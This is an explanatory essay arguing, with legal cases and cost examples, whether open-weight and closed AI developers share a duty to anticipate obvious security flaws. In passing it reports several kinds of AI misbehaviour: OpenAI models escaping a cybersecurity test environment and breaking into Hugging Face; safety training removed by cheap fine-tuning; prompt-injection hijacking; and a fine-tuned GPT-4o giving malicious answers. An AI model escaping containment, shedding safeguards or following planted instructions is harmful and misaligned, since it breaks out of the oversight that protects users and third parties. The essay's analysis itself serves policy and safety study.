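# Should developers of open AI models owe the same basic security duties as developers of closed ones?

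## Open and closed models, and the dispute over common rules

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. A developer sets them by training the model, which takes a great deal of money and computing power. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can then run the model without repeating the training, even if the developer doesn't know about it.

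Developers of closed models keep the model file on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models put the file on the internet for anyone to download, run and change. A few companies do both. OpenAI, for example, makes its money from closed models but has also published an open-weight one.

### What a developer hands over

The provider of a closed model controls all access to it. Customers need an account, so the provider can check who they are and block them. Their requests pass through its computers, where it can log them, look for patterns of abuse, and filter inputs and outputs. It can also replace a faulty version overnight.

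Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, described an example of a filter at work in the test notes it published with its own model. When Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy, Anthropic's coding tool automatically passed the request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A closed provider can also withdraw a model entirely. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, recalls that the US government pulled Fable 5 in June 2026. No government could have done the same to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, because ordering the developer to delete the download page would not stop the existing copies from running.

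All of these measures are safeguards, meaning anything that makes a model, or the service around it, less likely to cause harm. Account checks, logs and filters are part of the service, so they are not included when the developer publishes the weights. Other safeguards, chiefly the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, are built into the weights and are published with them, though they may not last.

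The reason is fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on new examples. Most fine-tuning is innocent. A hospital might use it to teach a model the hospital's terminology, for example. But the same procedure can remove a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. In another experiment it describes, researchers removed a closed model's protections using the provider's own fine-tuning service. Closed models therefore have this weakness too, but their providers can shut down the fine-tuning service or withdraw the altered model, which the publisher of open weights cannot do.

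In the strict sense, an open-source model comes with its weights, its code, information about its training data and a free licence. Brookings, the Washington think tank, places open-weight models between open-source and closed ones, because their weights are public but the methods that produced them are not. In everyday usage, people call both open-weight and open-source models "open-source". *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the model's weights with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. This is much more than the weights alone, but the list does not include the training data.

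There are usually other companies between a model's developer and its user. A site such as Hugging Face distributes the model file. A host runs the model on its own machines and sells access. A product builder turns it into a product such as a coding assistant, perhaps after fine-tuning it. Everyone in this chain after the developer, including the user, is a downstream actor.

The chain matters for large models because few individuals have the hardware to run them, even though anyone can download them. The Kimi K3 file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. Most people will presumably reach K3 through a host, which can check accounts and filter requests just as a closed provider does. (Moonshot is itself a host. It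 sold access to K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, so K3 was in practice a closed model during that time.) But a user who dislikes one host's rules can look for a laxer host or rent the chips, and Moonshot cannot stop them.

Developers can also use written warnings to pass responsibility to those who build on their models. In the same launch post, Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and asks builders who need firm boundaries to spell them out in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a builder gives a model. Moonshot knew of the flaw when it released the model, and told builders how to deal with it. Anyone drafting a security duty would have to decide whether such a warning is enough.

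### Three things called security

People in this debate use "security" to mean three different things, and a duty that suits one can make no sense for another.

File safety is about whether a downloaded model is safe to open. Some formats for storing weights can also hold program code, which runs as soon as someone opens the file. A malicious or careless release can therefore compromise a computer before the model produces any output. This is an ordinary software security problem and has little to do with how capable the model is.

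Robustness is a running model's ability to resist hijacking and misuse. In a hijacking, an outsider takes over a model that is working for somebody else, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the model reads, and the victim is usually the user. In misuse, the user asks the model for help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack, and the victims are other people. The distinction is important for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one has every reason to keep the protection against hijacking, but someone who means harm also has every reason to remove the protection against misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

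Weight secrecy means protecting unpublished weights from theft. It is vital for a closed provider because a thief who copies the file gets the model's abilities without the provider's filters, logs or account checks. An open developer has to guard its weights only until it releases them, since anyone can download them after that. Somebody still has to make sure that the file people download is the one the developer made, but that is a matter of file safety. A rule that every developer must keep its weights secret would forbid open release, so weight secrecy cannot be part of any duty the two kinds of developer might share.

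### The dispute of July 2026

Proposals for common rules predated the summer's dispute. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that they should undergo technical testing and auditing, and that authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Authorities could block the release of an open-weight model but not reverse it. In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led testing body. It would cover open and closed systems, American and foreign, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief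 Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by the 27th. The company conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but Uren (2026) noted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that one independent index ranked it second and another third. It was also much cheaper than its American rivals. Within two weeks of the launch, anyone would be able to download for free a model not far behind those the leading American companies were selling.

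Reports of a possible American crackdown followed within days. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several measures against Chinese models the year before:

- putting Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- an official advisory to discourage companies from using their models
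- an order that US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- restrictions on Chinese open models under the department's authority over domestic supply chains

Colleagues who feared for innovation had blocked all of these, but some of those colleagues had since left, and K3 revived the idea. The following week, senior officials accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, meaning that it had trained its model on the outputs of a model from the American company Anthropic. They stressed that they supported open-weight models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also reported that a joint British and American government evaluation had put K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, suggesting that the security risk was smaller than the commercial shock.

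The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but joined over the weekend. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, keep markets competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers to fund computing for startups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions".

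They also write that when many outsiders can examine a model, more of its vulnerabilities are found and defenders get tools to match the attackers'. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways that nobody outside can see.

Anthropic, by then the most prominent absentee, published Amodei's reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot put K3's weights online. He denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from Chinese models would not help, because the people likely to misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Before release, developers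 would have to test for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend).

Both camps had money at stake. Shepard (2026) pointed out that wider use of open-weight models sells more of Nvidia's chips. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American labs from competition but said this had never been his goal. These interests don't settle who is right, and the two camps' texts differ less than their quarrel suggests.

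Neither side wants a ban, and both want targeted legal and commercial measures against illicit distillation. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. Most importantly for a common duty, both sides accept that publication changes the risk. The signatories write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei says much the same about guardrails, monitoring and recall. The point also has support beyond the two sides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

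They disagree about whether openness improves safety on balance. The signatories' best evidence came from an incident only days earlier, in which OpenAI models, running with their safeguards off in a cybersecurity test, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but this meant sending them real attack commands, and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

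That is a benefit closed providers had failed to supply, but it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. Closed providers can also give vetted defenders special access, and Uren mentions two such programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He says tests should confirm or dispel this worry.

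The other disagreement is about timing. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the evidence before release. The two approaches can be combined for a closed model, because a provider that learns of a harm after release can still correct the model for everyone. If a harm is demonstrated only after open weights are published, the developer can't correct the copies already out. This favours testing first, at least where the possible harm is grave, and nothing in the letter rules that out. OpenAI, a signatory, later asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation before deployment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported. But a test that no modifiable model could pass would effectively ban such models, so the signatories have reason to ask what the test would require.

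In its framework of early August, the White House invited companies to submit closed models for voluntary review and left out open ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Amodei's position has not changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

This dispute concerned a handful of the world's most capable models. The industry proposals that Amodei welcomed would entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities, and the letter's signatories set out no precautions that a developer should take before publishing. Yet a small model can also arrive in an unsafe file or follow instructions hidden in a web page. The question here is whether developers owe other people the same basic duty to anticipate obvious flaws, whether they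 release a model openly or through their own service. Obvious flaws are flaws of a known kind that a competent developer would foresee or find with ordinary effort. This is a more modest question than whether the most capable models need a licence. If developers do owe this duty, what does it contain, and how far should it shrink for an open developer who cannot control the model after release or has little money?

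## What it means to owe the same duty

Suppose a law required every developer to log what people ask its model and to cut off anyone who seems to be planning an attack. A closed provider could comply, but an open developer could not, because its users run the model on their own machines. Although the law would require the same measures of both, it would amount to a ban for the open developer. Defenders of open models worry about such rules. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* blames a "fixation on model safeguards" for a series of American proposals that would discourage open releases of the most capable models.

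Most people who argue for equal treatment mean one standard of care that calls for different measures in different circumstances. Every driver must drive with reasonable care, and on an icy road that means driving more slowly. The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2026) takes this view of AI in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, arguing that the rule of liability should not depend on openness and that the public benefit of giving a model away does not cancel the ordinary reasons for requiring care. He traces the opposite belief to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) likewise rejects any argument that a generative model is lawful or ethical merely because it is open-source.

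Others would apply different standards to the two kinds of developer. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a study from the Washington think tank R Street, recommends "risk-tiered liability shields" for open-source AI, meaning protection from lawsuits that varies with the risk. Someone harmed by a careless open developer might then recover nothing, even though they could have sued a closed developer for the same carelessness. Under a single standard, an open developer would escape liability only if it took reasonable care or if more care would not have prevented the harm.

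Hardly anyone argues that open and closed developers should take identical security measures once they consider specific examples. The main disagreement is over whether one standard can fit both kinds of developer or whether open developers need a lower one.

### Anticipating, warning, preventing and paying

A developer can anticipate a flaw, warn people about it, prevent it, or pay for the harm it does, and a duty to do one of these doesn't have to include the others. Moonshot, for instance, anticipated a flaw in Kimi K3 and warned builders about it, but left them to prevent it. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay even for harm it could not have anticipated or prevented.

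In some areas of law these duties form a scale. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes *Lance v. Wyeth*, a Pennsylvania decision about drug makers, in which the court described a continuum from a warning, through a stronger warning, to keeping the drug off the market. How far along the scale a developer must go depends partly on who is in danger. A warning about hijacking can work because the builder who reads it can act on it. But the victim of a cyberattack never reads the model's documentation, and a warning addressed to the attacker is useless.

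Anticipation comes first, because a developer can't warn of a flaw or fix it without having thought of it. Open and closed developers are also most alike in this part of the duty, because before release both have the finished weights on their own computers and can test them.

Duties also differ in where they come from. A moral duty binds a developer even if no court can enforce it. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, and a tort duty usually leads to compensation only after somebody has suffered harm. A statute can penalise risky conduct whether or not it causes harm. As Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence. Developers can also take on duties voluntarily, as several did in 2023 when they promised the White House that they would test their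 models for misuse.

These sources of duty affect one another. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts can consult them when deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. Their example is the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. According to Choi, breaking a statute can count as proof of carelessness in itself, whereas following an official standard is good evidence of care but isn't conclusive.

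### How negligence works

Negligence is the tort of harming someone through carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence law is also where courts have worked out in most detail how one standard can require different things of different people. A claimant has to show that each of its four elements was more likely than not present.

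The first is a duty of care. Modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, and defendants seldom dispute it. But judges sometimes exempt a whole category of conduct, and have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A ruling that open developers owe no duty to people harmed by their models would be an exemption of this kind. Choi thinks some courts might accept a narrower exemption, for distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen when the developer released a free model.

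Next comes breach, which means that the defendant took less care than the standard requires.

Causation is often harder to prove. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, not just that the model caused it. If a developer carelessly skipped a test, the claimant has to show that the test would have exposed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong. But they refuse compensation when the harm is too remote from the conduct, and a third party's deliberate misuse can sometimes break the link between the two.

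Finally, the harm must be of a kind that the law recognises. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, but purely financial loss usually does not. This leaves a gap when an attacker hijacks an AI agent and has it make worthless purchases with its user's money, because the user's loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan describes a similar gap with a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. He argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

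### What a developer should have known

Nobody has to guard against harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, which lawyers call what the defendant "should have known". If courts asked only what the defendant actually foresaw, they would reward people who never think about danger.

Choi applies the test to AI. Everyone who builds models, from the unpaid hobbyist to the paid expert, would have to know what a reasonably prudent builder knows, just as courts hold a newly licensed teenager and a racing driver to the same standard on the road. A developer could not plead ignorance of a common technique, but would not have to adopt new research that is not yet established in practice. This standard is very close to the notion of an obvious flaw.

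The developer need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, as long as it should have foreseen harm of that general kind. For example, if planting hidden instructions in web pages is a well-known way to hijack models, the developer doesn't have to guess which page will carry them. Choi adds that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable. A developer has a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable when outsiders have retrained its model and it now behaves very differently from the original.

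The classic case on precautions that nobody in an industry takes is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, in fair weather. By noon a gale was blowing, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they carried no radio receivers, on which their crews could have heard about the change in the weather in time.

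Going without a radio was common practice, as Kierans and colleagues note, but it did not protect the tugs' owner from liability. A radio cost little compared with a cargo of coal. Judge Learned Hand wrote for the appeals court that common practice is usually what prudence requires, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that courts must have the last word, because some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

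An open developer that published a booby-trapped file could not defend itself by showing that other open developers don't check their files either. Nor could a leading closed company defend weak testing by showing that its rivals test just as little. Custom is still evidence of what is practical, but one group's custom may be a poor guide for the other. For example, every closed provider filters requests, but that isn't evidence that a developer who publishes weights could do so.

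### Weighing a precaution against the loss

Fifteen years later the same court, the Second Circuit, put the comparison of costs into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). An attempt to move one barge with a tug had accidentally set another adrift, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The employee who was supposed to watch it had gone ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. According to Casebriefs, a website of case summaries, Hand compared three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the size of the injury (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

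Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so in practice the comparison is between the burden and the reduction in expected loss. If a precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, a developer owes it when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

An example with invented figures shows how the formula treats two developers, one closed and one open, that have trained similar models. In either case the harm to other people, if it occurs, is $10 million. Each developer considers three precautions:

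- A check for program code hidden in the model file costs $5,000. A poisoned file could compromise the closed developer's servers, with its customers' data on them, or the computers of people who download the open model. The check cuts the chance of loss by 0.9 percentage points in both cases.
- Training the model to refuse dangerous requests costs $200,000. It cuts the chance of loss by 4 points for the closed model but by only 0.5 for the open one, because users can remove it.
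- Filtering dangerous material out of the training data also costs $200,000. It cuts the chance by 3 points for the open model and by 1 point for the closed one, whose provider has other ways to block the same requests.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented, closed model | Expected loss prevented, open model | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File check | $5,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | Both |
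| Refusal training | $200,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 | Closed developer |
| Data filtering | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | Open developer |

The same rule requires different measures from the two developers, but with these figures each has to spend $205,000. The open developer's loss of control over its model excuses it from refusal training, which would have achieved little. It also makes filtering more valuable, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can add knowledge it lacks.

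The result also depends on the size of the possible loss. Above $20 million, the closed developer would owe the filtering too. Above $40 million, the open developer would owe even the refusal training, though it is weak, and the two lists would be identical. Two developers whose models could do very grave harm may therefore have to take many of the same measures, even though no rule required identical measures in advance.

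Real cases are harder because precautions overlap, so a developer has to measure what each one adds to those already in place. The burden also includes more than money. Ramakrishnan points out that adjusting an open-weight model so that nobody can use it to cause a pandemic would unavoidably limit its use in legitimate biology. If filtering made the model $150,000 less useful to researchers, the burden would rise to $350,000, and the open developer in the example would no longer have a duty to filter.

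### Why not a stricter rule?

In the example, the open developer may lawfully skip refusal training. If someone then misuses the model in a way the training would have stopped, the victim bears the loss. Many scholars think this is unjust and would make developers pay for the harm their models do, even if the developers were careful. An English court gave the classic reason in 1880: someone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and if the profits won't cover the damage, the machine is a public mischief.

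Ramakrishnan replies that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models either. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. The same lessons help many honest students, but little of that benefit reaches the developer. If the developer had to pay for every theft, it might withdraw the model or restrict what it teaches about security, and society would be worse off. The argument is especially strong for open release, because a developer who gives a model away keeps even less of its value.

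Defenders of strict liability propose subsidies to make up the difference. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from disabling whichever abilities exposed it to lawsuits. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would do that, and he doubts that any legislature could design one.

His other main argument concerns harm too large for anyone to pay for. His example is a developer worth $5 billion that risks causing a $200 billion disaster. Basic safety measures costing $10 million would cut the chance from 2% to 1%. A $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5%, and a $200 million one to 0.1%. Under the Hand formula, the developer owes the $200 million programme, because it costs $150 million more than the $50 million one and prevents another $800 million of expected loss. Under strict liability, however, the developer can lose no more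 than the $5 billion it is worth. Moving from the basic measures to the $50 million programme would cost it an extra $40 million and reduce its own expected losses by only $25 million, so it would adopt only the basic measures.

Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays no damages, which gives it a reason to do more. If a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable, adopting it would be cheaper than taking only the basic measures, which have an expected cost of $60 million once the 1% chance of losing everything is included. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would encourage the $200 million programme too, but on his own figures a developer that cared only about money would still choose the basic measures. He concedes that, in general, liability of any kind gives too little incentive when the harm would bankrupt the company.

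Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that negligence covers only missing precautions, so a court couldn't fault a developer for dangers that no known precaution would fix. Ramakrishnan responds that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. On this view, a court could find a developer negligent for publishing a model's weights when it should have offered the model only through a hosted service. Legal doctrine seems to allow this, but it is less certain how often judges would go that far, since Ramakrishnan acknowledges that they sometimes dismiss such claims out of deference to legislatures or ordinary social practice.

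He sees benefits in publishing a model, for independent research and for competition, so he doesn't think it is always the careless choice. He writes that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers, though he calls AI's overall effect on that balance an open question. A court can take such benefits into account under negligence.

Product liability, the other main alternative, combines strict rules with some that resemble negligence. It is a poor basis for a common duty because it applies only to those who sell or commercially distribute a defective product. Ramakrishnan imagines a teenager who downloads an open model and harms himself at its urging, after the developer failed to test for such behaviour. Product liability arguably applies if the developer published the model for commercial advantage, but almost certainly doesn't otherwise,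 even though the carelessness and the injury are the same. Extending product liability to non-commercial releases would make everyone in the chain of distribution liable, including a hobbyist who puts the model into a free app. Negligence covers the developer in both cases and requires the hobbyist to take only the care that is reasonable for a hobbyist.

### The incentive not to look

Liability can work against a duty to anticipate because it can discourage companies from testing their models. If a company tests its model for some danger and finds it, the results help a future claimant show that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew. That knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that never runs the test avoids creating this evidence, although it also gives up the chance to point to its diligence in court.

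Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic substances, whose makers have had the same reason to remain ignorant. He thinks the problem is worse in AI. Regulators push the makers of many other dangerous products to test them, but AI developers face no comparable pressure, and society depends on them to discover what their models can do. Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that a product causes harm is even more costly to a company that must pay regardless of fault.

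The "should have known" standard only partly removes the advantage a developer gains from not knowing about a flaw. If a competent developer would have run a certain test, a court can treat one that didn't as though it had seen the result. This works for known kinds of flaws. When the danger is new, nobody can say which test the developer ought to have run or what it would have shown, so the developer still benefits from not knowing.

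Open release affects the incentive in two ways. Outsiders can test published weights, so an open developer cannot count on a flaw staying hidden. But after a cyberattack, victims may be unable to prove which downloaded model the attacker used, whereas a closed provider's logs could provide that evidence. Ramakrishnan observes that the need to prove causation can therefore favour the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a developer must at least weigh that advantage against the risk that a court will find it careless for choosing the riskier form without a good reason.

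He suggests several changes that legislatures could make. A developer that loses a lawsuit might pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or if it had not used independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors might be personally liable. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and he wants the law to require the most advanced developers to investigate their risks, with independent experts checking that they do. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for relying on tort law instead of detailed regulation, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now writes that they are emerging.

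### Is "reasonable care" too vague?

A developer might fairly complain that it still doesn't know what the duty requires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) describes great confusion over what "reasonable care" meant during the debate on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required it of some AI developers. A large company can hire lawyers to guess what a jury will think, but a university group or a startup may decide that it is safest to publish nothing.

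Choi, who favours a negligence standard, concedes much of this. After decades of trying, people still disagree about what counts as reasonable practice in software development, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others. Early AI standards have not helped much. NIST's framework lists broad values such as safety, fairness and privacy, leaves the thresholds to human judgement, and says that experts don't agree on how to measure them. Choi is more hopeful about the longer run, because commercial developers all use fairly similar techniques and may settle on common methods.

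In the meantime, Choi suggests borrowing the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, who are liable when they depart from their profession's established customs. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following any of them is enough. This standard would be easier to follow, but it gives up much of what *The T.J. Hooper* secured. If no open developer checked its files, none would be liable under this standard for failing to do so. Choi's partial answer is that some practices are so plainly unacceptable that a court can condemn them without expert testimony. He recommends drawing up lists of the worst AI practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

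The stricter alternatives are not much clearer. Some scholars would limit strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. Ramakrishnan asks whether that phrase covers the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, and argues that a court could decide only by weighing risks and benefits, much as it does in a negligence case.

The vagueness also matters less for some precautions than for others. Nobody knows the true probabilities that go into the Hand formula, but a developer can ask how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the answer. In the example above, the file check is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of loss by at least 0.05 points. The estimate was 0.9, so it could be 18 times too high and both developers would still owe the check. Data filtering is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance by at least 2 points, and the estimate for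 the open model was 3. Two competent developers could easily disagree about whether filtering meets that threshold. A legislature could therefore require the file check of everyone with little risk of error, and leave filtering to the general standard until the evidence improves.

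## Which flaws are obvious enough that a developer must anticipate them

A check for program code hidden in a model file is easy to require of everyone, because the danger is familiar and the check costs little. Other flaws are harder to judge. Four questions help to decide whether a developer should have seen one coming:

- Did the public already know about this kind of flaw when the developer released the model?
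- Could a competent developer have found it with ordinary effort?
- Would the harm be serious?
- Did the developer have a remedy at the time?

A flaw is obvious if flaws of its kind were publicly known and ordinary effort would have found it. The developer's duty then depends on how serious the harm could be and what remedies are available. Developers don't need to look for flaws that could do only trivial harm. If a serious flaw has no remedy, the developer must warn the people who can protect themselves, or withhold the model if the danger is grave enough.

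Public knowledge includes published research, official warnings and accidents at other companies. A developer that knows more than the public has to act on what it knows. Ordinary effort means using tools that already exist, such as a free file scanner or a published collection of attacks, but not inventing new attacks. The effort expected also grows with the danger, so a developer should search longer for flaws in a model that can break into a company's network than in one that translates recipes.

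A remedy should count only if the expected harm it prevents outweighs its burden, including the loss of whatever good the model would have done, as in Hand's formula. Otherwise every flaw would have a remedy, because a developer can always prevent harm by releasing nothing.

### Novel flaws, incurable flaws and ordinary misuse

Some flaws surprise everyone when they are first found. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Companies that sold fine-tuning in 2024 could not fairly have been expected to test for this, but companies that sell it now can be, because the result has been published.

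Other flaws, such as hijacking, are well known, but nobody can get rid of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within NIST that tests AI models, helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The UK government reports that every system its AI Security Institute has tested is still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

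A single successful attack doesn't prove that a developer was careless, because every developer's model has fallen to at least one. But the 13 models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable models weren't always safer. A model's weakness can therefore reasonably be called obvious when it falls for well-known attacks that comparable models resist. CAISI also found that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. A developer with little time could start with the attacks that beat robust models.

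A model can also work as intended and still help someone do harm. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished two kinds of harm in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. Deployers, meaning whoever runs the model, deliberately seek some harms, such as cyberattacks, and want to avoid others, such as a security hole in a model that a critical infrastructure company uses. CISA thinks developers can more readily build in protection against the unwanted harms. It expects malicious deployers to get around many of the protections against the harms they seek.

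A model has an obvious flaw if it helps a user who has announced a plan to swindle someone. Writing a polite letter for a swindler who hasn't revealed the plan is not a flaw, because the request looks like anyone else's. Whether the developer must fix the obvious flaw is a separate question, since refusal training may achieve little in an open model.

### Unsafe files and unlawful images

For years developers usually saved weights in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can start any program. The Python manual has long included a warning not to open untrusted pickle files. In February 2024 JFrog, a software security company, reported that its scans of Hugging Face had found about a hundred models containing working malicious code. One gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it.

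Hugging Face had already introduced a remedy in 2022: safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. Yet Kellas and colleagues found in *PickleBall* (2025) that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Most of those files were presumably harmless, and a developer with an old model may have reasons to keep the format. But scanners miss some malicious files, so for a new model, using safetensors is a better remedy than scanning, and it takes almost no extra effort.

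Closed developers and hosts run the same risk when they load files from outside. In April 2024 the security company Wiz reported that it had used a malicious pickle file to get into the systems behind Hugging Face's hosting service. Unsafe files are an obvious flaw for everyone who publishes or loads them.

LAION-5B is a harder case because so few of its entries were flawed. LAION, a German nonprofit, published it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. He used LAION's safety scores to pick out likely entries, then compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the matches.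 Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

That is about one entry in 1.8 million. Someone who checked 10,000 random entries would have had roughly a 1-in-180 chance of finding even one, so LAION could have spent weeks on spot checks and found nothing. Fingerprint matching was the right tool, and large internet platforms had been using it for more than a decade. The danger had been public since 2021, when Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe found pornography and images of rape in LAION's earlier, smaller collection.

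After Thiel's report, LAION withdrew the collection, used lists from child-protection groups to remove 2,236 links, and republished it in 2024. As a small nonprofit, LAION may have needed those groups' help to get the fingerprints, but it could have asked before first publishing the collection. Developers who trained on the collection had the same reasons to check it, whether or not they meant to publish their weights.

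Removing the links would still have left a larger problem, which Thiel pointed out. A model that learns from both pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. Anyone who publishes an image model now has had ample notice of this risk. CISA suggests filtering the training data of widely distributed models to make such abilities less likely.

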